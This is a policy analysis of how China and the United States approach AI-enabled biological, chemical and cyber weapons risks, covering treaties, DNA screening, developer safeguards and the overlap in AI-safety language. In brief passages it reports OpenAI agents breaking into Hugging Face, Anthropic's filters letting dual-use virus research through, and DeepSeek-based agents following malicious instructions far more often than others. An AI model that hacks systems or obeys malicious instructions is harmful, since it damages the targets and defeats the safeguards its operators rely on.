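Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them. After a break-in at Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model because restricted American ones were less useful. A security researcher interviewed for Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* feared that restricting the best American systems while Chinese models improved would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate attacks.

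The other main beneficiaries are countries that can't build such models themselves. Chinese models have spread quickly in Africa and Latin America, where a ministry or university can run and adapt one without a foreign company's permission. These countries had reason to worry in June 2026, when American export rules forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models from foreign users. China has made access part of its diplomacy. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and the commerce ministry promised members easier technology exports, Xinhua reported.

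China would also gain influence if other countries adopted its models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects those countries to accept Chinese technical standards as well, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". A Chinese regulator who blocked a dangerous model would therefore give up some diplomatic influence as well as sales.

People who worry most about biological misuse reply that the argument about defenders is much stronger for software than for biology. If an open model finds a flaw in a browser, the developer can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly, even with a good vaccine design. Vaccine researchers could also use the strongest models through vetted accounts, so the weights don't need to be public.

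This is a strong argument for treating biology separately, but its strength depends on how much a model helps someone build a weapon. Gupta and colleagues confirmed no material uplift for biological weapons in the model they tested. Removing a narrow set of weapons knowledge before publication might be a fair compromise, since most users in poorer countries would never need it. Public health laboratories in places with frequent outbreaks could be an exception, because they may need help with the same viruses and are among the least able to get a vetted account with an American company.

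## Are treaties or developer safeguards meant to stop AI-enabled weapons?

To stop AI-enabled weapons, Chinese officials emphasize treaties more, while American officials rely more on the companies that build the models. Their policies differ less than their speeches, because China also asks developers to filter weapons data, and President Trump has proposed using AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Treaties mainly bind governments and safeguards mainly affect a company's customers, so neither does much to stop a government that secretly uses a downloaded model.

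### What the treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and, according to The Washington Times (2025), has 189 member states. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on the purpose of the work, a vaccine laboratory may legally keep a pathogen that would be illegal in a weapons programme. The ban applies whatever tools are used, so a government that used AI to design a pathogen for a weapon would already be breaking it.

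Each member must also outlaw such work on its own territory, so the convention also covers terrorists and companies. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many governments don't submit them, and nobody inspects the laboratories. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may hold a veto. Russia tried this in 2022 with accusations about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, described the convention as in effect "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

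The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors. Members had to destroy their chemical weapons, and they must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants to check the declarations. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a November 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office.

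The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but routine inspections focus on listed chemicals and certain types of chemical plant. If an AI model helped a chemist design an unlisted poison, making it for use as a weapon would still be illegal, but inspectors would be less likely to find it.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 deals directly with terrorists and other non-state actors. It binds every UN member, including the few that have not joined the conventions. Governments must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for them to try. Governments must also guard dangerous materials and control exports. A Security Council committee collects governments' reports and arranges help for those that need it, but has no inspectors.

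The resolution doesn't mention AI, but it covers technology on a country's own control list that could be used to design or make these weapons. China's proposed export controls could therefore bring some AI technology within the resolution's scope.

### Why biology has no inspectors

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to fill this gap. Governments would have declared certain facilities and accepted visits, and a new organisation would have investigated suspected breaches. The talks collapsed in July 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the visits would not catch cheats but could expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. European governments had supported the protocol, so the dispute was not simply between China and the West.

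The technical objection to inspecting for biological weapons is serious, because the same equipment and materials have peaceful uses. An inspector who finds fermenters, freeze-driers and a stock of anthrax may be looking at a vaccine plant. Lewis recalls that officials once considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. Chemical inspectors face a similar problem at pesticide plants, but they can test for particular molecules and compare the quantities with the records. Checking quantities works less well for biological weapons, because a programme can keep a few vials of an agent and grow the rest shortly before use.

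Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. Supporters of inspections can reply that a system doesn't have to catch every cheat to be useful. Hiding a programme would become more expensive if a government had to declare its laboratories and admit inspectors, because it would have more buildings, staff and purchases to explain. AI weakens this reply a little by moving some of the design work onto computers, where inspectors would see nothing unusual, but scientists would still have to grow and test the organism somewhere.

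### China's case for treaties

The Chinese government wants to reopen the question of verification. In the white paper, it called for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" and supported a new global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. Such an agency could resemble the OPCW, which verifies compliance with the ban on chemical weapons.

AI has almost no part in this plan, because the white paper's warning about AI covers dual-use chemicals but not biology or hacking. The chapter on non-proliferation warns that scientific progress gives non-state actors more ways to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but it does not mention AI. The separate section on AI is about military use. Even so, in AI Safety in China's view, the white paper was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with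 dual-use chemicals.

China and the OPCW held several joint events, including a workshop on AI and chemical safety and training for inspectors. The Chinese government presented these as ways to help countries carry out the chemical convention. Chinese officials may have raised AI in connection with chemistry partly because the OPCW can organise such work, while biology has no comparable organisation.

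China risks little by supporting biological verification while the United States opposes a protocol, because inspectors are not going to visit Chinese military laboratories any time soon. The 701 chemical inspections are better evidence that China would accept inspectors, although a pesticide factory is usually less sensitive than a biodefence institute.

China also wants treaties to protect its access to technology. The government objected in the white paper to countries that limit developing countries' peaceful use of science "in the name of nonproliferation". Shearer, Vahey and colleagues explain that Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to cooperate and give the broadest possible access to biology for peaceful purposes. Without a protocol, each member decides for itself how much that requires.

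This matters for AI because the main American remedy is to deny access. A Chinese diplomat could argue that an American company violates the spirit of Article X when it refuses service to all Chinese biologists, and an American diplomat could reply that the convention also forbids members to help anyone acquire a biological weapon. Both arguments have some basis in the text, but they are hard to reconcile when the same model can help make either a vaccine or a weapon.

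Another Chinese initiative, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, is less formal than a treaty. Chinese scientists and foreign colleagues, including researchers at Johns Hopkins University, completed the guidelines in 2021. They are principles that universities and institutes can write into their own codes of conduct, for example that scientists should be trained to consider how others might misuse their results. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, endorsed them.

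The guidelines were written before today's chatbots, but they address professional scientists like those in Anthropic's five biological cases. Filters designed to stop novices often miss such people. A code of conduct might make a scientist reconsider a risky experiment, but it would do little if the scientist's employer had ordered the weapon.

The other initiative concerns AI directly. In November 2025 about 40 experts working under the World Internet Conference proposed a UN-centred system for managing the risks of advanced AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The experts noted that only a small group of countries takes part in joint safety tests, and they made three main proposals:

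- Countries would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive fields related to missiles and CBRN weapons.
- They would share testing tools and platforms to give each other early warning of danger.
- In an emergency, agreed procedures would allow them to suspend risky experiments and stop the deployment of a model.

This plan combines the two approaches by having governments use international rules to control what developers do. The proposal could influence the Cyberspace Administration of China, which organises the conference. But AI Safety in China noted that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. The proposal is therefore better evidence of what experts want than of what Chinese leaders have decided.

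### Stopping the customer and the order

The Western approach starts with safeguards that the model's developer controls, such as filtered training data, refusals, monitoring and bans. A developer can also offer vetted access, checking a scientist's identity, employer and purpose before relaxing the filters. A virologist can then get help that the company would refuse an anonymous customer. Vetting also requires the company to judge foreign institutions it may know little about.

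These measures can fail even when the company controls the model. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton quotes Anthropic's explanation of a case in which its filters let a user through. Anthropic said Claude supplied the information because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening the organism. Weakened viruses are a standard basis for vaccines, so blocking all such work would shut out many honest scientists.

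American safeguards also depend heavily on voluntary restraint, which the Belfer Center considers vulnerable to commercial pressure. It proposes that the government define the required level of safety and license private auditors to enforce it. Once these domestic rules were in place, the United States would extend the system abroad through treaties and shared technical standards, whereas China wants to start at the UN.

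Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a second barrier between a design and a weapon. When a laboratory sends a genetic sequence to a supplier, the supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences before making it. If there is a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want it, and can refuse the order. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a commercial chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook.

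American screening rules cover federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, so a buyer can look for a careless one. Buyers can also split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order them from different companies. The Belfer Center wants compulsory screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), checks on customers and mandatory reports when a customer fails them. It also proposes a central system that would reassemble split orders and use AI to estimate what an unfamiliar sequence would do in human cells, because an AI-designed sequence might not resemble anything on the list of known dangers.

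Screening does not stop someone who steals a pathogen, collects it from nature or extracts a toxin from a plant. A well-equipped laboratory could also make its own DNA. The Belfer Center therefore proposes requiring federal licences for sensitive equipment and tracking its resale. These controls would burden small companies and universities, but unlike a model's refusals, they can't be removed by retraining the model.

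### Each side borrows the other's remedy

Since 2024, China's standards committee, TC260, has asked, but not required, developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, chose on its own to remove cyberattack material from its October 2026 model. Both measures are the kind of developer safeguard that Western policy favours.

Western developers, meanwhile, have started asking for treaties. In a video address to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let governments assess the abilities of advanced models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on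 frontier AI*, 2026).

The proposed ban would add little for most governments, which have already promised not to make biological weapons, whatever the method. It could still be useful if it required them to test models or regulate developers, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not specifically require. The verification system would be the more important part, and much harder to agree on.

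The American government showed little interest in international controls. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security, but the report does not indicate that he took up Amodei's proposal. Russia's representative wanted each country to set its own controls. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) sums up the two main positions as an American rejection of international AI controls and a Chinese call for shared governance. Amodei's proposal was closer to the Chinese position than to that of his own government.

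### What became of Trump's verification plan

Trump surprised arms control specialists on 23 September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The United States had resisted verification for more than two decades, so even a mention of it was significant. Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

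The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. The United States submitted no working paper when members met in Geneva that December. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno held a lunchtime event on 15 December.

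DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He said AI could "possibly" support verification later, but when he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he did not connect it with AI. The American speakers then avoided questions about how to test such a system or keep it trustworthy.

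Some of these uses are sensible. A model could compare a country's yearly report with its scientific publications and equipment purchases, and identify a laboratory missing from the report. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains that AI cannot create a verification system that the convention's members have not agreed to. AI can only help them collect, compare and interpret information within the existing rules. Someone would still need the right to visit the laboratory and ask about it.

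Distrust would be another obstacle. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an accusation based on the output of an American model trained on data they had not seen, and American officials would have just as little reason to accept one based on a Chinese model.

AI Safety in China saw possible common ground between Trump's and DiNanno's support for AI-assisted verification and a proposal by Xiao Xi of Jilin University for UN-based cooperation on biosafety. The overlap is limited because the Chinese government wants a binding protocol, while the United States has offered software but no new legal duty. As a practical compromise, Fluegel suggests that the United States supply AI tools to poorer members for medical research and yearly reports. This would help the United States meet its Article X obligations and would also promote American technology, which China might not welcome.

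### The talks in Geneva

The convention's members have been discussing reforms in a working group set up by their 2022 review conference. They failed to finish in December 2025. That month, Russia blocked the agenda of the annual members' meeting, although it had earlier praised Trump's idea. The group scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026.

The group had only five negotiating days left after the August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). It was supposed to make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification. Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a mechanism for reporting scientific developments, which could eventually keep members informed about AI. They remained deeply divided over transfer controls. Some countries wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others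 wanted to keep their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon. China's complaint about restrictions on peaceful science is part of this dispute.

On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group, which was again meeting in Geneva, that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe "from which the world never recovers". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he warned AI could dramatically increase the danger.

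Even a successful session would not set up inspections. The December 2025 draft included a proposal for another working group to develop verification measures and consider whether to make them legally binding. The next review conference is due in 2027, and any protocol would then need to be negotiated and ratified. Lewis doubts that the UN is the right place to begin talks on AI and biological weapons, because each extra participant makes agreement harder. He thinks an agreement needs the support of the leaders of the major nuclear powers. A small negotiation would be better suited to getting that support than the open UN process China prefers, but a deal among a few powers would leave out many countries where an attacker could work.

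### Which remedy reaches which attacker?

The remedies differ most in whom they can stop:

| Attacker | Developer safeguards | Controls on DNA and equipment | Treaties and Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur using a commercial chatbot | Refusals, monitoring and bans can all help | A careful supplier can refuse the order | Governments must make the attempt a crime |
| Terrorist group running a downloaded model | Only knowledge removed before release helps | Often the best chance of noticing the group | Governments must make the attempt a crime |
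| Scientist with an apparently legitimate project | Filters aimed at novices may miss the work | Weak, because the institute is a trusted customer | The scientist's government must prevent weapons work |
| State programme running a downloaded model | Filtering helps little, because experts can supply what is missing | Weak, because the state can make its own materials | Illegal for members, but only the chemical convention has inspectors |

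A state weapons programme that uses a downloaded AI model is the hardest to stop. Its government has promised not to make the weapon, but nobody has the right to inspect for biological weapons. The model's developer can't see what the scientists ask, and they may not need a DNA supplier, which could otherwise screen their orders. Other countries would have to rely on spies, defectors and noticing unusual purchases, or on the programme's leaders deciding that the weapon is too dangerous to use.

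The Chemical Weapons Convention is more useful than developer safeguards against a state's chemical weapons programme because its inspectors examine factories, regardless of which AI model the chemists used. A small secret laboratory could still escape inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

Terrorists with a downloaded model are easier to stop than a state, since they usually need to buy supplies from companies that can report them. Resolution 1540 and DNA screening could reinforce each other here. A government could meet part of its duty under the resolution by making screening compulsory, without waiting for negotiations in Geneva or for any AI company to act.

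Detecting an outbreak early helps no matter who caused it. The Belfer Center recommends monitoring wastewater and air for unusual pathogens and preparing to make vaccines quickly. These measures would limit deaths from an attack, though they cannot prevent one, and would also help against natural disease. China and the United States could share these methods with less risk of teaching each other how to make a weapon.

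### Why hacking has rules but no ban

No treaty bans cyber weapons. Governments have instead agreed at the UN on voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In its white paper, China strongly supported this framework and called for new global rules, but it was cautious about applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace. American officials maintain that existing law applies there.

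In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention. Countries that join must make unauthorised access to computers a crime and help each other investigate. The treaty is about policing, so it does not forbid governments from hacking each other.

A ban on hacking tools would be much harder to agree than the ban on biological weapons. Armed forces have found germs unpredictable and difficult to use, whereas intelligence agencies use hacking tools every day and would not want to give them up. Defenders need many of the same tools to test their own systems. A ban would also be hard to verify, because an agency can copy a program in seconds and hide it on an ordinary computer.

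AI doesn't change what the norms prohibit, so an attack on a hospital is just as unacceptable if an AI agent carries it out. Responsibility is less clear when nobody ordered the attack. Under the norms, governments should not knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, that norm would have applied to the American government only if officials had known about the break-in while it was happening.

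## How do analysts explain the overlap in language?

Researchers comparing Chinese and American AI documents find similar warnings about weapons and hacking, but the wording alone doesn't show why both sides chose it. Analysts offer four main explanations: both sides saw the same technical evidence, Chinese experts adopted terms from international science, governments find the terms useful in diplomacy, and each government added AI to its existing fears. The most direct evidence is for the adoption of terms from international science. Shared technical evidence probably explains much of the shift in attention towards hacking in 2026, while domestic security concerns better explain why Chinese rules put political content first.

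### What the comparisons found

In an early comparison, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by technical and policy leaders and found people in both countries who worried about loss of control over AI. Because they looked for prominent people, their findings don't show how common this worry was.

Siddiqui, McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a more systematic method to find promising subjects for talks between China and the United States. In April 2024 they gathered 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in their original languages. They coded 430 quotations using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, and compared how each country's documents described risks and ways to govern them.

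Analysts found moderate overlap between Chinese and American documents on dangerous capabilities in general, and quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the Chinese drafters treated weapons information as dangerous content that a chatbot must not produce, while American developers were more concerned with what a model could enable someone to do. Two quotations could therefore fall under the same heading even though one drafter wanted to test whether a model refuses and the other wanted to test what it can do.

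The documents were written before the first risk catalogue from TC260, China's standards committee, so the overlap on weapons did not begin with that catalogue. The comparison predates the shift towards hacking and includes no European or British texts.

In a newer study, Zhang and colleagues argue that the dangers covered by California's law "directly parallel" those in TC260's framework, but acknowledge that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They also found that practice fell short of stated commitments on both sides. Eight of the twenty signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments had not published the promised safety framework, including all three Chinese companies that the study lists as signatories.

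*The Essential Convergence*, a July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, makes the broadest claim of agreement. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), *The Essential Convergence* covers jurisdictions including China, the United States, the EU, India and Brazil. It identifies four extreme risks: cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control.

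These are almost exactly the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so the group may have fitted other countries' documents into a list already familiar in the West. The group also wants a global compact on these risks, which gives it a reason to emphasise agreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the report, presents testing before release as the strongest point of agreement. Its examples include Trump's executive order and the Shanghai framework, both voluntary. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) pays more attention to the differences, contrasting Washington's voluntary cooperation with China's mandatory filing.

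### What would support each explanation

More than one explanation can be true, but they lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same technical evidence | Both sides change their documents soon after the same test result or incident | New evidence appears and only one side responds |
| Terms from international science | Shared authors, translations, citations and distinctive phrases | Similar wording appears where the drafters had no contact |
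| Diplomatic advantage | Warnings appear in speeches to foreigners but not in domestic documents | Officials impose costly measures at home without publicising them abroad |
| Domestic security | Each government puts its established fears first | A government gives priority to a risk unrelated to its earlier concerns |

### The same technical evidence

Hacking best supports this explanation. Both governments learned of Mythos in April 2026 and gave AI-enabled hacking more prominence within five months. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that senior Trump administration officials had openly mocked AI safety. They began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed them on Mythos. They had little reason to change their minds unless the model's abilities worried them.

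Biology fits less well. By 2025, testers in China and Britain had found that models could beat experts at some written laboratory tasks, yet CAICT did not discuss CBRN risks when it ranked AI dangers that November. Gewirtz attributes Beijing's relative lack of concern about AI and these weapons to its assumptions about how AI differs from existing capabilities, and thinks those assumptions may be changing. If he is right, Chinese officials may have seen similar results and concluded that AI gave attackers little extra help, which would fit the findings of Gupta and colleagues.

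### Terms from international science

Some Chinese and American experts have worked directly on what AI terms mean. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution. The participants have produced three reports on AI terminology.

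In the same collection, Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, bases her warnings about AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse on the international report led by Bengio. Chinese institutions have also borrowed a model from abroad. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

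AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) shows how Western ideas can change before they reach Chinese readers. The researcher examined 61 Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. Most summarised the essays neutrally, but only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four. One financial outlet translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. Another translator replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

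Chinese readers therefore received much of the Western threat model, but with one of its main suspected actors left out. The researcher thinks self-censorship and readers' interests explain the omissions better than government orders do. The study doesn't show that officials read these articles, but it cites research by Matt Sheehan on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into the regulatory process.

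Experts who write together can also agree more easily on a list of "misuse" risks if they don't have to discuss what governments do with the technology. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had contributors from CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei, and from foreign organisations such as SaferAI. The report recognises that military AI brings serious risks but excludes it from its scope.

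Borrowing explains where a term came from, but not what officials mean by it. Zhao's point about *anquan* is relevant because an official can adopt the usual Chinese translation of "AI safety" without giving up the word's older political meaning.

### Diplomatic advantage

Gewirtz recalls that Beijing initially gave the Biden administration "a cold shoulder" when the administration tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda. Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls. They later agreed to talk because the world expected the two powers to show leadership and because they saw little downside. This supports the diplomatic explanation for the dialogue itself, though officials could also have been worried about the risks.

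The explanation works less well for the language on weapons. MIRI's memo collects Chinese statements that show a willingness to cooperate, including speeches at Davos and the UN Security Council, but none of those it quotes mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. MIRI is mainly interested in loss of control, so it may have passed over some examples. Still, if Chinese officials were using warnings about weapons mainly to impress foreigners, more of them should appear in prominent speeches. The most detailed warning is instead in a technical catalogue from TC260.

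Sheehan and Singer make a related argument for taking that catalogue seriously. At the UN meetings a week after its release, China presented a different initiative, about spreading the use of AI. From this they conclude that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic.

American policy has also changed, and Just Security describes both governments as now trying to manage AI risks without constraining development. Lists of dangers and voluntary measures suit that aim, so some of the similarity in language may come from a shared reluctance to regulate.

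### Domestic security

Alex Colville of the China Media Project makes the best case that Chinese and Western actors use the same words for different fears. He was answering Sheehan and Singer, among others. Singer had cited the Chinese companies' December 2024 safety commitments as evidence of a surprising consensus with foreign developers. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen signatories had also contributed to the 2025 standard on generative AI, whose list of risks begins with political content. He thinks the standard is probably a fair guide to what "safety" means in the commitments.

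Colville also examined sample test questions that a key body in the drafting of the standard helped create. In these questions, some academic research and public art counts as possible "terrorism and extremism". He then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's recommended some but added similar praise. A researcher comparing documents by keyword could count "terrorism" as a shared concern even if the two sides had very different people in mind.

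But Colville was writing in July 2025, two months before TC260 published its detailed passage on terrorists and weapons knowledge. That passage is hard to mistake for a rule about political speech. Sheehan and Singer agree with Colville that content control has driven China's binding AI rules, and differ from him mainly over how much the newer concerns matter.

Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese regulators tend to follow a sequence he calls "control, harness, govern". With the internet, they first controlled speech, then used the technology for economic growth, and later dealt with problems such as monopolies and personal data. He thinks AI is just entering the third phase. If so, the early focus on censorship doesn't mean regulators will ignore weapons and hacking. People involved in the 2025 catalogue told him that misuse and loss of control were on the agenda, but that they did not yet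 know what they thought about them. That uncertainty would help explain why TC260 wrote about weapons in guidance while the binding rules still dealt mostly with content.

Sheehan also offered what he called a "half-baked" theory about why Americans worry more about terrorists with biological weapons. He suggested that Americans see themselves as a target for terrorists from all over the world, while Chinese officials associate terrorism mainly with one ethnic group at home and feel besieged mostly by the United States.

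Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, both rejected the theory. Gewirtz said the Communist Party is intensely preoccupied with outside enemies and worst cases. He suggested a comparison with Japan, which has had a sarin attack. If such experiences shape fears about AI, Japanese officials should be unusually worried about chemical misuse, but nobody in the discussion knew whether they were. Schneider added that people in China can hardly discuss terrorism in public. Chinese documents could therefore understate official concern, and coding more of them would not fix this.

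### Distrust of motives

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from non-state actors. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. He thinks Beijing sees dialogue as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. He would limit talks strictly to safety and combine them with "maximum pressure", including tighter export controls.

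McGuire also writes that China has long sought such a dialogue, which seems to conflict with Gewirtz's memory that China was unreceptive. Perhaps Beijing became interested later, or wanted talks on different terms. China's record on chemical inspections is also evidence against his pessimism, although AI models are more commercially sensitive. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) agrees with McGuire about the shared interest, but doubts that talks from "a position of declared superiority" work like talks between countries that both feel vulnerable.

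CNAS goes further than McGuire. It acknowledges that any capable model without adequate safeguards poses some risks, but argues that the most significant risks come from China's political system. On this view, a Chinese warning about misuse offers little reassurance, because the government issuing it is the main threat. None of the paper's six recommendations involves working with China.

This is a reasonable way to think about Chinese state hacking, but it works less well for terrorists, who can misuse either country's models. CNAS also cites a finding that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is evidence of weak safeguards, which Chinese developers could improve without any change in China's political system.

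Chinese writers have similar doubts about the United States. The introduction to Guancha.cn's interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), describes nearly a decade of American efforts to "hem in" Chinese technology, from restrictions on Huawei to a reported proposal to ban Chinese AI models. Xiao Qian is more conciliatory, but she also objects that Washington increasingly justifies export controls and investment restrictions on national security grounds. She fears that if each side sees every advance as the other's gain, cooperation on safety will become politically difficult when it is most needed.

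American policy gives these critics plenty of evidence, but rivalry with China can't explain all of that policy. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also cut off American allies, and China has since proposed AI export controls of its own. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and she doesn't think the two governments have to settle these suspicions first.
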